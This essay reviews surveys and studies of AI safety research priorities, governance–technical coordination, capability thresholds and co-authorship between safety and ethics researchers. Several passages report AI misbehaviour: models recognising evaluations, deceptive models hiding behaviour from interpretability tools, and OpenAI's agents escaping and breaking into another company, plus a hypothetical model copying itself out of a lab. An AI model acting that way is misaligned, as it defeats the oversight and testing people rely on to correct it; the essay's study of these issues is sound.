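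Alignment researchers also misjudged their colleagues' views. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking), within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. Most thought safety work and capability work were compatible, but they expected their colleagues to disagree. Two respondents complained that the questions about this were unclear, so part of that gap may be noise. Respondents were also more hopeful about making real progress before AGI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be.

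So researchers knew what their colleagues favoured but misjudged some of the beliefs behind it, which matters for coordination. Someone who wrongly thinks the rest of the field expects AGI in five years may not propose a ten-year project, or may read a colleague's choice of a quick project as panic. Agreement on a ranking is also fragile if people reach it for reasons they have never compared, because new evidence could change some people's minds but not others'.

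It is unclear how far the survey's findings apply beyond its respondents. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each one. One reader, who had abandoned the survey because it was too long, guessed that the people who finished it were junior and only loosely involved. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent had funding for their work, about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year, and 18 per cent helped to lead an organisation. These figures are reasonable evidence against the reader's guess, but most respondents were under 30 and only about 40 per cent had spent two years or more in the field, which partly supports it.

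Respondents could also withhold their employer's name, and none of those who gave it named Google DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which for years was the home of the theoretical work that ranked last. A few dozen answers from those two places could have shifted the ranking. A staff member at MATS, the fellowship programme, reported that applicants and interested mentors for summer 2024 had priorities similar to the survey's, with interpretability and evaluations ahead of theory. This gives the ranking some outside support, but MATS applicants tend to read the same websites as the survey's respondents, so the two results are not entirely independent.

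Although they favoured some agendas over others, the same researchers generally thought that current work was not on track to solve alignment before AGI, and that existing agendas left many plausible approaches unexplored. In their written answers, which AE Studio summarised with a language model, they complained of poor coordination, a few people having too much influence, and the lack of an objective way to measure whether research had made a difference. AE Studio cautioned against concluding that all theorists should take up interpretability. It had an interest in saying this because it pursues neglected approaches that would mostly fall into the unpopular theory group, but its data support the caution.

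### Votes for the same agenda, for different reasons

Interviews can uncover reasons that a rating scale doesn't capture. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, held from March 2023 to February 2024, about what they expected from AI and what the field should do about it. McLean chose them partly for their seniority and variety of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, which McLean considered a serious gap because many participants criticised MIRI.

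Asked which research would reduce the risk most, six people named mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's workings, and two spoke against it. Four chose evaluations that study a model's outward behaviour, and four wanted more work on or for governance. The most popular agenda therefore had the support of about a third of the experts. (The others did not necessarily oppose it, as McLean points out, since not every subject came up in every interview.)

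Supporters of interpretability disagreed about why it was worth doing. Nanda classed it as "big if true", meaning that it might not work but would matter a great deal if it did. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought it close to indispensable, because a deceptive model could pass any test of its behaviour and only a look inside could rule deception out. Cotra, who later joined METR, thought evaluations might provide 85 per cent of what was needed. She thought interpretability might in theory provide all of it, but that researchers had "no traction" and perhaps no time. A survey would record both Nanda and Hubinger as supporters. But a string of disappointing papers would give Nanda a reason to try something else, while Hubinger, who saw no alternative, would have grounds to push harder.

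Four of the interviewees also worried that people in the field do not think for themselves enough. "There's probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring," one of them, Ole Jorgensen, told McLean. If so, polls overstate the support for popular agendas, because they count a senior figure's judgment again for each researcher who defers to it.

The newest polls come from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In September 2026 it published the views of a 14-member panel, along with 1,444 votes from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. Those votes were spread over 15 questions, an average of 96 per question. Many readers presumably answered more than one, so the number of voters was probably much smaller than 1,444.

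Most forum voters (84 per cent) agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was much less sure. Its answers averaged +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and were spread widely on both sides. One panel member thought hiding would become likely only if developers trained models hard against the tools, and did not expect serious trouble "with reasonable precautions".

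Different people answered a different question in 2024, so this is not evidence that interpretability's standing has fallen since then. The 84 per cent may also include some of the agenda's strongest supporters, since a researcher can believe that today's tools would fail against a deceptive model and conclude that the tools need more work.

The samples were skewed in other ways too. CaML acknowledges that its panel probably cares more than most alignment researchers about animals and about s-risks, meaning futures with vast amounts of suffering. On average, the panel leaned towards the view that extra work on s-risks matters more than extra work on existential risks such as extinction (+1.2), while the forum voters leaned equally far the other way (−1.2). Someone could cite the first figure as evidence that the field accepts s-risk research, or the second as evidence that it doesn't.

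Ambiguous wording also made the forum poll hard to interpret. Voters divided most sharply over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Supporters of the statement tended to mean that the community does little compared with what is at stake, and opponents that it does more than the general public would, so both can be right. Voters also read "suffering", "consciousness" and "post-AGI" in different ways, and CaML could not tell whether someone who chose the middle of the scale held a moderate view or had no idea. Clearer questions would surely remove some of the disagreement that polls pick up, but not the disagreement between Hubinger and Cotra.

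### Why no verdict arrives

Safety researchers have no agreed test of whether a method works, so they cannot settle disputes of this sort by showing that one does, as researchers in most applied sciences can. The outcome they care about most is the absence of a disaster, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence when the model may detect that it is being tested. *AI in 2025* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised evaluations 58 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Evaluations were among the most popular agendas of 2024, and their results have become harder to interpret as models improve.

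Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Labs combine several safeguards and do not reveal the full combination, while outside researchers mostly test one method at a time. A detector that catches 60 per cent of bad behaviour could help greatly or hardly at all, depending on how many of those cases the existing safeguards already catch, and outsiders usually cannot find that out. The open research group EleutherAI has tried a few hundred combinations of methods, but without knowing what the labs run.

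Many results will also come late. Researchers cannot test defences against superintelligence on a real one, so they use present models as stand-ins and argue about how similar the two are. In the meantime, they favour agendas they can test. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another of McLean's interviewees, thought that purely theoretical projects had not worked well and that the current ones would not either. Hubinger defended MIRI's older theory because there had been no capable general models to experiment on at the time. But he thought that the best work had since become entirely empirical, and that empirical work had looked much less attractive three or four years earlier. An agenda's reputation can therefore change a great deal without anyone refuting it.

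Differing assumptions about future AI are an even bigger reason the question remains open. Suppose that studying today's language models is worth 10 if the first human-level AI resembles them and nothing if it does not, while a theoretical agenda is worth 5 either way. Researchers should then prefer to study language models if they think the probability of resemblance is above 50 per cent. A researcher who puts it at 70 per cent will choose language models, and one who puts it at 40 per cent will choose theory, even though they agree about how much each agenda would be worth in either case.

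McLean's experts were divided on this point. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected general intelligence to grow out of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was the exciting breakthrough of its day. Two of the seven thought the field should concentrate on language models whatever the odds, since nobody can study a system that does not exist. In the sum above, this means b is small. Language models have improved enormously since then, which ought to have raised most people's p. But *AI in 2025* still warned that a new kind of system could make large parts of current safety work irrelevant.

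Research in the field can also win approval through either forum votes or peer review, and the results do not always match. Two of McLean's experts wanted more contact with universities because they thought forum posts get less scrutiny and are worse on average. The argument for forums is that they are faster. Academics and forum readers also use different terms, and Arb Research had to search for "steerability" because some academics prefer it to "alignment". An agenda can therefore be well known in one group and unknown in the other. Some of AE Studio's respondents suspected that the field's loose standards reward good communication more than good research.

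Finally, there is too much to read. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv had received almost 9,000 support tickets in the latest month alone. Before AI tools, few people wrote papers so fast that its volunteer moderators had to restrain them. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. It also intensified a wider debate about how to protect the scientific literature from easily produced machine-written work, which Jones (2026) covers in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*.

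Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, notes that rejected papers count towards the limit and that nobody may have more than three submissions active at once. Avasthi objects that volunteers' free time, rather than the pace of research, now determines how much science enters the record each month. But the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. If that is right, the rule will constrain independent researchers who work alone with AI tools but hardly affect a big lab's safety team.

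The submission totals cover every subject on arXiv, but its AI category has grown much faster than arXiv as a whole, more than sixfold in two years according to Avasthi. This growth makes safety agendas harder to judge. The Shallow Review included at most 800 items for a year in which *Whose Safety?* counted 1,282 accepted conference papers, using a broader definition of AI safety. The Shallow Review already predicts that the field will outgrow a list made by hand, even with help from language models.

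AI may soon write much of the safety research. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith was especially concerned that people's difficulty in evaluating such work could hinder it. An AI system could write hundreds of papers on a promising agenda in a few months, long before the few specialists able to check the agenda's central claim had done so.

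## Why do governance and technical research coordinate poorly?

In 2019 a researcher read a small sample of the documents that people in AI governance were circulating privately. The documents all seemed to assume that a lab could build AI that was both safe and competitive (about as capable and cheap as an unsafe rival) if it spent a reasonable amount on safety. The main job of governance was then to stop labs from skimping on safety to get ahead. Many technical researchers had come to doubt this assumption. They suspected that no feasible amount of spending would be enough, and that governments would eventually have to agree to slow, limit or stop AI development. The researcher was worried, and asked on the field's forums whether this impression was correct and how the two groups could close the gap.

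### Two assumptions and two policies

Suppose safety costs a tenth of a lab's budget. Every lab might be willing to pay if its rivals did, but a lab that pays alone falls behind. Minimum standards and audits solve this problem by making every lab pay. The labs can still compete, and nobody has to decide how fast AI should advance.

If labs can't afford to make AI safe, the same rules achieve little. Every lab could spend its tenth, pass its audit and still release a dangerous system. The useful policies would then be those that delay dangerous systems, such as a cap on the computing power used for training or a treaty halting some kinds of research. These require rival states to cooperate and a way to check compliance. Each kind of policy also looks harmful to people who hold the other assumption. A halt needlessly gives up the benefits of AI if labs can easily afford safety, and an audit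 gives false reassurance if nobody knows how to make the system safe.

The same researcher noticed that many technical people had stopped looking for a complete solution and wanted partial ones that would buy time for international agreement, or that would work only if countries already cooperated more than they did. Meanwhile, the plans in the governance documents depended on technical researchers making AI safe, so each group was relying on work that the other was not doing.

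Some readers had the same impression, though another's was quite different. One who agreed suggested convincing researchers at a few well-connected organisations that safe, competitive AI was out of reach, and asking them to tell their governance colleagues. The questioner doubted that this would work, because people who lose hope may leave, and knew of at least one person who had quit a safety organisation partly for that reason. Those who stay will then seem more optimistic than the whole group of people who have tried, and few of them think it is their job to publish evidence of how hard the problem is.

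The most interesting reply quantified the disagreement. Its author estimated about a 10 per cent chance of transformative general AI within 20 years, a 6 per cent chance of one that resisted correction, and a 5 per cent chance of the extreme cooperation that a halt would need. Given those odds, the author thought more people should work on extreme cooperation while a good share of governance researchers kept developing moderate proposals, which were more likely to succeed and would build credibility. This is a reasonable defence of dividing the work, but it requires the people with moderate proposals to know that their plans might not be enough, and the documents gave little sign that they did.

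The odds are also out of date. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who now sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He also thinks it pretty likely that the process will have to slow down.

In 2023 another forum post described a similar mismatch between different groups. By then, governance researchers at organisations close to effective altruism shared many of the technical researchers' doubts, but people in or near government still talked mainly about getting every lab to pay for safety. The Americans among them added that China must not get ahead. The author had spoken to only about five such people. The 2019 question also rested on a small sample, so the two posts are better evidence that the mismatch existed than of how common it was.

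### What national security officials think now

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample. It reports a survey of 111 people, carried out for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, typically for ten years.

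These respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. Yet when they rated ways to prevent a catastrophe, they put testing models first, technical safeguards second and international coordination last. They may have rated coordination low because they thought it unlikely to happen, not because they opposed it, since 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons.

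In their written answers, respondents complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. Their favourite remedy therefore depends on technical work they do not think their government can do.

The sample probably overstates how well informed officials are, because 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, campaigns against building superintelligence before anyone can do it safely. The survey also closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, which may have changed some views.

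Officials are sometimes more worried than technical researchers. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser who discusses the finding in the paper, was surprised, having found much less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. Either group could be right, because the security experts may know more about attackers and the biologists more about how often experiments fail.

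### How the two groups lose touch

Legislation and research run on different schedules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise on what should replace it. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out the following June, and a weaker bill, SB 53, became law that September. A two-year project on measuring dangerous abilities, begun in response to the veto, would have finished a year too late to inform SB 53.

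Starting early is also risky, because nobody knows when politicians will become interested or in what. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that policy groups had spent nearly two years trying to use the attention that followed ChatGPT, but that the opportunity had been too small for their ambitions. The LessWrong user robo (2024), in *robo's Shortform*, worried instead that people would be unprepared for a large opportunity. If 40 per cent of people realised that AI could take over, governments would need to know what to do, and robo complained that almost nobody on the site was writing about that. robo argued that for a decade technical people had tried to stop others from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and had thought it gauche to ask for a law.

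The two groups also need different kinds of evidence. A safety researcher can publish a result from one model in one setting, and colleagues will wait to see whether it can be replicated, but an official drafting a rule this month has to decide whether to rely on it before then. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that fast publication and weak standards for repeating experiments leave policymakers unable to tell good findings from noise, which makes it easier for industry to influence them.

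Some policymakers, for example, see system prompts, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, as a way to govern AI. They reason that they can influence what a model does by inspecting and restricting this text. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) compares policy documents on system prompts with the research, and finds that the policies are often based on the assumption that these instructions control a model reliably. The technical evidence does not consistently support that assumption. A rule based on it could give regulators a false sense of control, even if every company obeyed the rule.

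Differences in vocabulary also make coordination harder. Machine learning researchers usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, while many civil servants use it to mean a study of whether a government programme worked. Some of IST's respondents disliked the terms AGI and superintelligence, and accused companies of manipulating the definitions to attract investment. Different vocabularies also make it hard for each field to find the other's work. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) searched a collection of 93,684 records for research that connects AI testing with diplomacy and statecraft. The search needed separate lists of terms for AI, technical governance and statecraft, followed by a check of 500 records it would have excluded, in case relevant work had used different words.

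Much of the discussion that could correct such misunderstandings happens in private. The 2019 question was possible only because someone had shown its author documents that most technical researchers never saw. Some strategy papers stay private because people fear information hazards, and others take years to reach a publishable form. When the 2023 post asked whether anyone was working on the mismatch, one reader replied that it deserved study but probably not in public, since people were probably already studying it privately. If they were, researchers outside those private discussions could not benefit from the work.

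Staying within one subfield is usually better for a person's career. A doctoral student in machine learning needs papers at the main conferences, while a think tank analyst needs officials to read short briefings. The student therefore gains little from writing a memo on how a regulator should test a model, and the analyst gains little from developing a new testing method. Some people cross over anyway, including at least one alignment researcher who went on to draft bills, but they give up some of their standing.

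Few people know both fields well. Several of the Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise, which leaves the government dependent on the companies it may need to regulate. IST's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an exercise that went wrong. Participants from industry kept waiting for the officials to use powerful AI tools and act decisively. The officials answered that industry had the expertise, and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy.

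### What happens to a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab promises, or a law requires, stronger safeguards. Thresholds depend on both governance and technical research, because officials care about harm and researchers measure what a model can do. Information can be lost at each step in applying a threshold.

Labs write most thresholds themselves. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) lists Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. The definitions differ, so if two labs built equally dangerous models, only one might have to act. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their thresholds and how they assess them, but does not set a common threshold.

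Suppose a lab promises extra safeguards for any model that "substantially helps" a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. An official may read this as a statement about how likely an attack is. The lab's staff have to decide what counts as substantial help and basic training. Their decision sets the threshold, and it may appear only in an internal document.

Next, someone has to choose an evaluation. The lab can't ask novices to make a real weapon, so it uses substitutes, such as exam questions about laboratory methods or a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless procedures with and without the model. Suppose volunteers complete 40 per cent of the steps with the model's help and 25 per cent without it. Statistics can show whether the 15-point difference is likely to be real, but not whether it is substantial or how much help with harmless procedures reveals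 about dangerous ones. Cybersecurity testing has similar limits. Mengesha cites Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who found that even sophisticated evaluations of a model's hacking ability fail to capture real-world risk.

The result may well be inconclusive. If the lab must show that its model is below the threshold, an inconclusive result triggers the safeguards, but if someone else must show that the model is above it, the release can go ahead. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. However, Mengesha points out that repeated false alarms damage a threshold's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Balancing these errors is a political choice about other people's safety, but a company's technical staff often make it.

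More information is lost as people pass the result on. The testers know how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, which safeguards were on and whether the model seemed to notice the test. Executives get a summary, the public gets a shorter, redacted version, and a legislator's aide may hear only that the model was below the threshold. For instance, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave little hint of how close the company's private estimate of its speed-up was to a factor of two.

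Information also gets lost in the other direction. Hospital and emergency planners have some idea of how large an attack they could cope with. Knowing this would help a lab decide how much risk to accept, but the planners seldom have a way to tell the people who design the tests.

Putting a trigger into law does not remove these problems. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Governor Newsom's own officials said that California's new law, SB 53, did not apply when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into another company. This is probably because the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the escape seems to have hurt nobody. Safety researchers would define the danger by the model's behaviour rather than its consequences, so they would see the escape as the kind of warning they had hoped to catch.

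Even where a law applies, regulators may hear about an incident at different times. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the American think tank CSIS, found that New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California and the European code of practice set deadlines that depend on the incident's severity.

### When prevention fails

A lab's safety policy probably explains when to withhold a model or tighten security, but not what anyone outside the company should do if the lab detects the danger too late. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap, and gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a lab's computers but fails to improve itself further. The lab, the cloud companies whose machines the model might use and several governments would all need to act, but each would be guessing what the others planned. Some of them might be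 discussing the problem for the first time.

Mengesha blames incentives. Everyone benefits if society can absorb a shock, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, so each would rather leave it to others. Vague plans also give managers more freedom. Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation even harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, players had to contribute enough money between them to avert a shared loss. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. The comparison with AI is plausible, since labs cannot agree on where the dangerous thresholds lie, but companies that deal with each other for years have more chances to build trust than players in a short experiment.

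The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans for gaps or conflicts. A company with a good plan might get easier access to government contracts, and one that failed to act on its plan might forfeit a bond. A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular drills.

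Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, and Mengesha warns that it could use the wrong scenarios, that companies could file impressive plans they couldn't carry out, and that everyone could feel safer than they were. The underlying diagnosis is better supported, because respondents in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' study independently described the lack of any process for acting on a sign that people were losing control of AI.

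Still, labs and governments can sometimes act together, as they did in response to the cryptography weaknesses announced in December 2026. Software security has long-established practices for disclosing flaws, and government agencies responsible for protecting communications. No one is as clearly responsible for handling an escaped model, so Mengesha's warning applies much better to that case.

### Policies that nobody takes up

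Governance researchers have a related problem within their own field. In a 2025 post, the former head of a Washington advocacy group estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every person trying to get a policy adopted. Many ideas therefore had nobody turning them into text that a politician or company could use. The post listed eleven of them.

One proposal, first made in 2020, was a clause that would commit an AI company to share extraordinary profits with the rest of humanity. The original paper set out a possible scale of payments, but nobody had drafted the language for a company's charter. Another proposal was a system for monitoring large clusters of chips. A technical paper had worked out how often inspectors would need to visit, and other researchers had discussed features that could be built into the chips. It remained unclear who would inspect the clusters,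 what the penalties would be and who would pay for the new hardware.

The post advised writing the actual law or contract, because drafting forces the author to answer such questions. The advocacy group had learned this when congressional staff kept asking which department would run the regulatory office in its model bill. The obvious candidate was NIST, the federal standards agency, but it did not want to enforce anything. That came out in conversations with NIST employees and would not have turned up in a review of academic papers.

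One reader objected that the field ought to propose many more policies than it drafts. A few policies probably matter far more than the rest, and some that look good turn out to be impractical or harmful, so it is sensible to discard most of them. This objection is a good reason not to treat all eleven orphaned policies as waste, but it assumes that somebody examined and rejected the discarded ideas, when the complaint was that nobody had picked them up. The complaint's author also had an interest in the conclusion, having run an organisation that depended on donors to fund advocacy. Another reader thought that transparency rules, at least, were not neglected, because several bills already covered them. Even a shared list of neglected policies might not change much. Someone who had tried to coordinate American advocates found that the effort helped somewhat, but that groups with different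 funders and principles did not drop their own plans because they knew about each other's.

Hashim and colleagues report that by November 2026 part of the AI safety community had given up on policy because they thought there was no time for it. They expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself, perhaps as early as the following summer. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, calls this a terrible plan, since the only option left is to persuade the companies to slow down voluntarily. Hashim accepts that the prospects for a federal law within a few months look grim, but points to California. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended in November that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on this with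 the legislature in January.

Neither Hashim nor Piper says how many researchers have given up. Someone who is good at finding flaws in models may also do more by continuing that work than by writing to a legislator. But a cap on self-improvement needs a definition and a test, and METR and Anthropic struggled to measure how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work even with extensive private data. If the people who understand that difficulty stay out of the legislative process, California is more likely to pass a cap that doesn't cover the risks they fear.

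### Technical AI governance as a bridge

Some researchers have tried to make the work between the two fields a field of its own, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) calls technical AI governance. Such work can show where rules are needed, help officials compare the options, and make rules easier to enforce or obey. The paper illustrates the need for it with watermarking, which places hidden signals in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic had embraced watermarking, although it was unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted, or would still work as AI improved.

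The paper has 33 authors from universities, think tanks and companies. It arranges the problems in a grid. One side lists what a regulator or developer might need to do, such as assess, verify or secure. The other lists what they might do it to, including data, computing power and the models themselves. The problems in verifying computing power, for instance, include proving where a chip is and what it has been used for. A separate table sorts the problems by the reader's training, so a cryptographer can find a useful one without first learning how a treaty works. This makes it easier to move between the two fields, at least for technical people.

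Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer, and take no position on whether the policies that motivate the problems they list are desirable or would work. These limits are sensible for a catalogue this broad, but they mean that a researcher could solve every problem in it without asking whether safe, competitive AI is possible, the question that divided the two groups in 2019.

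Later work has started to fill that gap. Bucknall, Soder and colleagues held the field's first workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025 (*Workshop on Technical AI Governance*, 2025), and a second followed in Seoul a year later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers that its governance team contributed to the second. One is about how governments could lose the option to control AI if they wait too long, and another is about whether spreading a training run over many sites would defeat limits on computing power.

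A third, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), starts from an imagined international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would have to restrict some research as well as chips, because better algorithms could make up for the missing computing power. The paper explores how countries could verify each other's compliance. The work is at an early stage, but it gives serious attention to the policy that, according to the 2019 question, governance researchers were neglecting.

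The new field of technical AI governance still lacks a consistent venue of its own, according to Soder and Wei's proposal for the Seoul workshop, *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*. This matters to young researchers, who need somewhere to publish. Demand for the field's tools is also growing faster than the tools are being developed. More than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists attended a conference in Washington in March 2026, and *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* reports a recurring concern in many sessions that evaluations and standards were not keeping pace with what governments asked of them.

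Government institutes bring governance and technical expertise together in one organisation. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, employs researchers who test new models and can explain results directly to officials, including doubts that a published summary would leave out. *Position Statement*, from the European think tank interface, argues that governments need such people at every stage, from informing a rule to enforcing it. But having an institute is not enough: the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, yet IST's respondents still described a government that could not check companies' claims for itself. Either the centre is too small for the job, or its work does not reach the defence and intelligence staff who need it.

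Fellowships could supply more people who know both fields. Some place technologists in government, as TechCongress does in congressional offices. The effect of these placements is hard to judge because outsiders can rarely see an adviser's influence on a bill. The larger programmes mostly train safety researchers, so they may be widening the imbalance between the two fields.

### Are a few translators enough?

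Specialisation is usually efficient. A researcher who studies the internals of neural networks and spends a year learning administrative law loses a year of research and still knows less law than a lawyer. With 600 technical researchers and, say, 300 in governance, there are 180,000 possible pairs, and hardly any of them need to talk. A few people who understand both fields could share the important findings between the two groups with a fraction of the effort.

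California offers some support for this view. Anka Reuel co-led the paper that mapped technical AI governance, helped organise the first workshop and co-wrote the California report. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 53 was designed to implement the report's recommendations without alarming industry. A few well-placed experts can evidently influence a statute. The law still missed the summer's most famous incident, but that does not show that the experts explained the technology badly, because politicians had also weakened the bill to get it passed.

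A few translators are probably enough when one side knows what to ask. An official who wants to know how often inspectors must visit a data centre needs only one good answer, so it does not matter if only three people in the country can give it. Translators are much less reliable when a plan rests on an assumption that nobody has questioned. The governance writers of 2019 had not asked whether safe, competitive AI was achievable, so a translator who waited for questions would have had nothing to pass on. It took someone who had read both groups' work to notice the disagreement. To catch such disagreements, governance researchers need to write down what they expect technical work to deliver and show it to people who might tell them that it won't, but not every specialist has to learn a second field.

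## What do publication records show about the divide between AI safety and AI ethics?

People who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics often sound like rival camps. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all labs to stop training frontier models for at least six months. Some of the most heartfelt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the harm AI does to society. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas explained in 2024 that these critics thought the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. In a July 2023 post reproduced by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender objected to calling the divide between safety and ethics a schism, and thought the framing got the history wrong.

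A public quarrel doesn't show whether two groups of researchers work together. Publication records can show some of it, because papers list their authors.

### Measuring distance with five people

A co-authorship network has a dot for each researcher and a line between any two who have written a paper together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and Dev and Ella work on ethics. Ana, Ben and Chloe have all written with one another, Chloe has written with Dev, and Dev has written with Ella, so the network has five lines.

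Homophily is the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. Here it means the share of links that join two people from the same community, which is four out of five, or 80 per cent. Links drawn at random would give about 40 per cent, because four of the ten possible pairs among five people are from the same community.

The shortest path between two people is the route with the fewest links. Ana's shortest path to Ella has three links and runs through Chloe and Dev. If Chloe leaves the field, no path remains between the communities, and homophily rises to 100 per cent.

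### The 83 per cent figure

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, applied these measures to papers from 2020 to 2025. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues, most of which focus on machine learning or language processing. The search used 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on 225 papers, it found about 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but it also returned many irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model to screen the nearly 12,000 papers that the full search returned, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90 per cent of them.

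Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label each paper. Papers with only safety terms counted as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers together, and left out authors with only one paper.

In the resulting network, 83.1 per cent of links stayed within one community. To test this against chance, the pair built 1,000 networks by shuffling the community labels among the same people, and 1,000 more by giving everyone the same number of links but to random partners. The real figure was well above the figures for both sets. The published percentages imply that random pairing would have given about 51 per cent.

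The paper describes these links as joining people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be right. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51 per cent) had mixed records. The paper also reports homophily of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. Those figures produce 83.1 per cent only if the network has just two groups, so the calculation must have either excluded the mixed authors or counted them as safety or ethics researchers.

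The paper does not say which, but its definitions rule out the first. If Chloe has a pure safety record and Dev a pure ethics one, they cannot have written a paper together, because it would appear in both records. A network of pure authors would therefore have a homophily of exactly 100 per cent. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have put each mixed author on one side, presumably the side with more of the author's keywords. Someone with nine safety terms and eight ethics terms would then count as a safety researcher, and that person's work with other safety researchers would count as insularity. The 51 per cent figure probably overstates how many people work seriously on both subjects, because a single stray term makes a record mixed and the safety list includes words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation".

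A more basic problem is that the labels and the links come from the same papers. Two people whose only papers are two they wrote together get identical labels, even if one is a philosopher and the other an engineer, so their link always counts as within one community. This inflates homophily, and shuffling the labels does not correct for it, because shuffled labels are unrelated to what a pair wrote together. A fairer test would label each person using only the papers written without the other. Homophily would probably still exceed chance, but by less.

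### What the sample leaves out

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly because they hadn't been reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. Their sample also had no forum posts and few lab reports, so it left out much of the writing that safety researchers use to keep up with one another. They dropped people with only one paper, which removed 78 per cent of the authors, including most newcomers. The sample is also lopsided, because two conferences devoted to ethics supplied 1,349 of the papers and safety has no real equivalent.

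The choice of papers can greatly change how connected safety researchers appear. *What holds AI safety together?*, a project by social science doctoral students, mapped 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, hand-picked as the field's canon. More than 95 per cent of the 1,815 authors were in a single connected network. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, only 40 per cent of pairs of safety researchers can reach each other within seven steps. The two measures differ, but a collection of famous papers also tends to favour well-connected people. Readers of the project thought 200 papers were too few and suspected that the selection had missed much of the work from fellowships such as MATS.

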